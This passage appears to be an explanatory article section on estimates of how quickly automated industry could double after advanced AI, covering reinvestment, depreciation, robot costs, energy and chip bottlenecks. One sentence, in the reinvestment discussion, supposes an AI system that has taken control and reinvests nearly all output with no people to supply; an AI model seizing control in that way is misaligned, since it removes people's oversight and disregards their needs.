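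### How much output goes back into growth

When a reader called the estimate too slow, Davidson pointed out that it assumes 100 per cent reinvestment. About 20 per cent of output is reinvested today, and at that rate doubling would take five times as long. Forethought's doubling time would then be five to ten years instead of one to two.

Depreciation slows growth further. Reinvesting a fifth of US manufacturing's value added would provide $520 billion a year. If a tenth of the sector's $5.4 trillion of capital wears out each year, replacing it would cost $540 billion, leaving nothing for growth. An automated industry would grow quickly only if its owners consumed a much smaller share of its output than people do now.

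Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months, and argues that competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of what they make. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader doubted this, asking who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that the owners might want weapons or vast projects instead of consumer goods. An AI system that had taken control and had no people to supply could reinvest nearly everything.

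Past growth was slower even in countries that invested heavily. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* reports that South Korea's capital stock once grew by about 13 per cent a year, doubling in just under six years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought, while the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. All of that growth depended on human workers, so it does not set a limit on what robots could do.

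### The case that the estimate is too slow

The reader who called Forethought's estimate "systematically too slow" thought it underrated superintelligence. The note uses fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as an upper bound on how fast machines could eventually multiply. The reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, and Davidson conceded that "upper bound" was the wrong term. This dispute is about the eventual limit, whereas for the first doublings the note assumes AI that matches top human experts but does not exceed them.

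A more practical reason to expect faster growth is that robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought expects the growth rate to double with every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubles every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings would take 4.4 years instead of the ten years they would take at a constant growth rate. But cheaper robots don't make steelworks or power stations cheaper, and Forethought warns that the type of capital that improves most slowly could limit the growth of the rest.

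Production methods could change too. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months using only existing or past methods. Automated plants would not need offices or drivers' cabs. Their owners could buy cheap machines that wear out quickly, since an industry that doubles every year gains little from machines that last 30 years. If robot labour were cheap, they could also return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed more people per tonne of steel but needed less capital.

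An engineer who read that part estimated that a machine shop that copies itself could double in about five weeks. The largest gain in speed came from making everything five times smaller, because many processes run faster at a small scale. The engineer noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The miniature shop would also have to build full-size machines at some point, which takes longer.

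Energy might not hold growth back for long either. Binder calculates that thin solar panels designed to last one year, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could within about ten days generate as much energy as was used to make them. The power system could double in weeks, even after accounting for factories and delays. Some of the technology is not yet produced at large scale, and Binder thinks production of robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer.

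Readers pressed hardest on chips. One argued in the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that chip production could become the bottleneck, perhaps after four doublings, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chip plants are a small share of the capital and that building more of them early could make up for the lead times, but admitted not having studied the question in detail.

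In a forum post sharing Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, the poster objects more broadly that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the calculations assume robots that can already do all the work. They estimate how fast such robots could multiply, but not when anyone will be able to build them.
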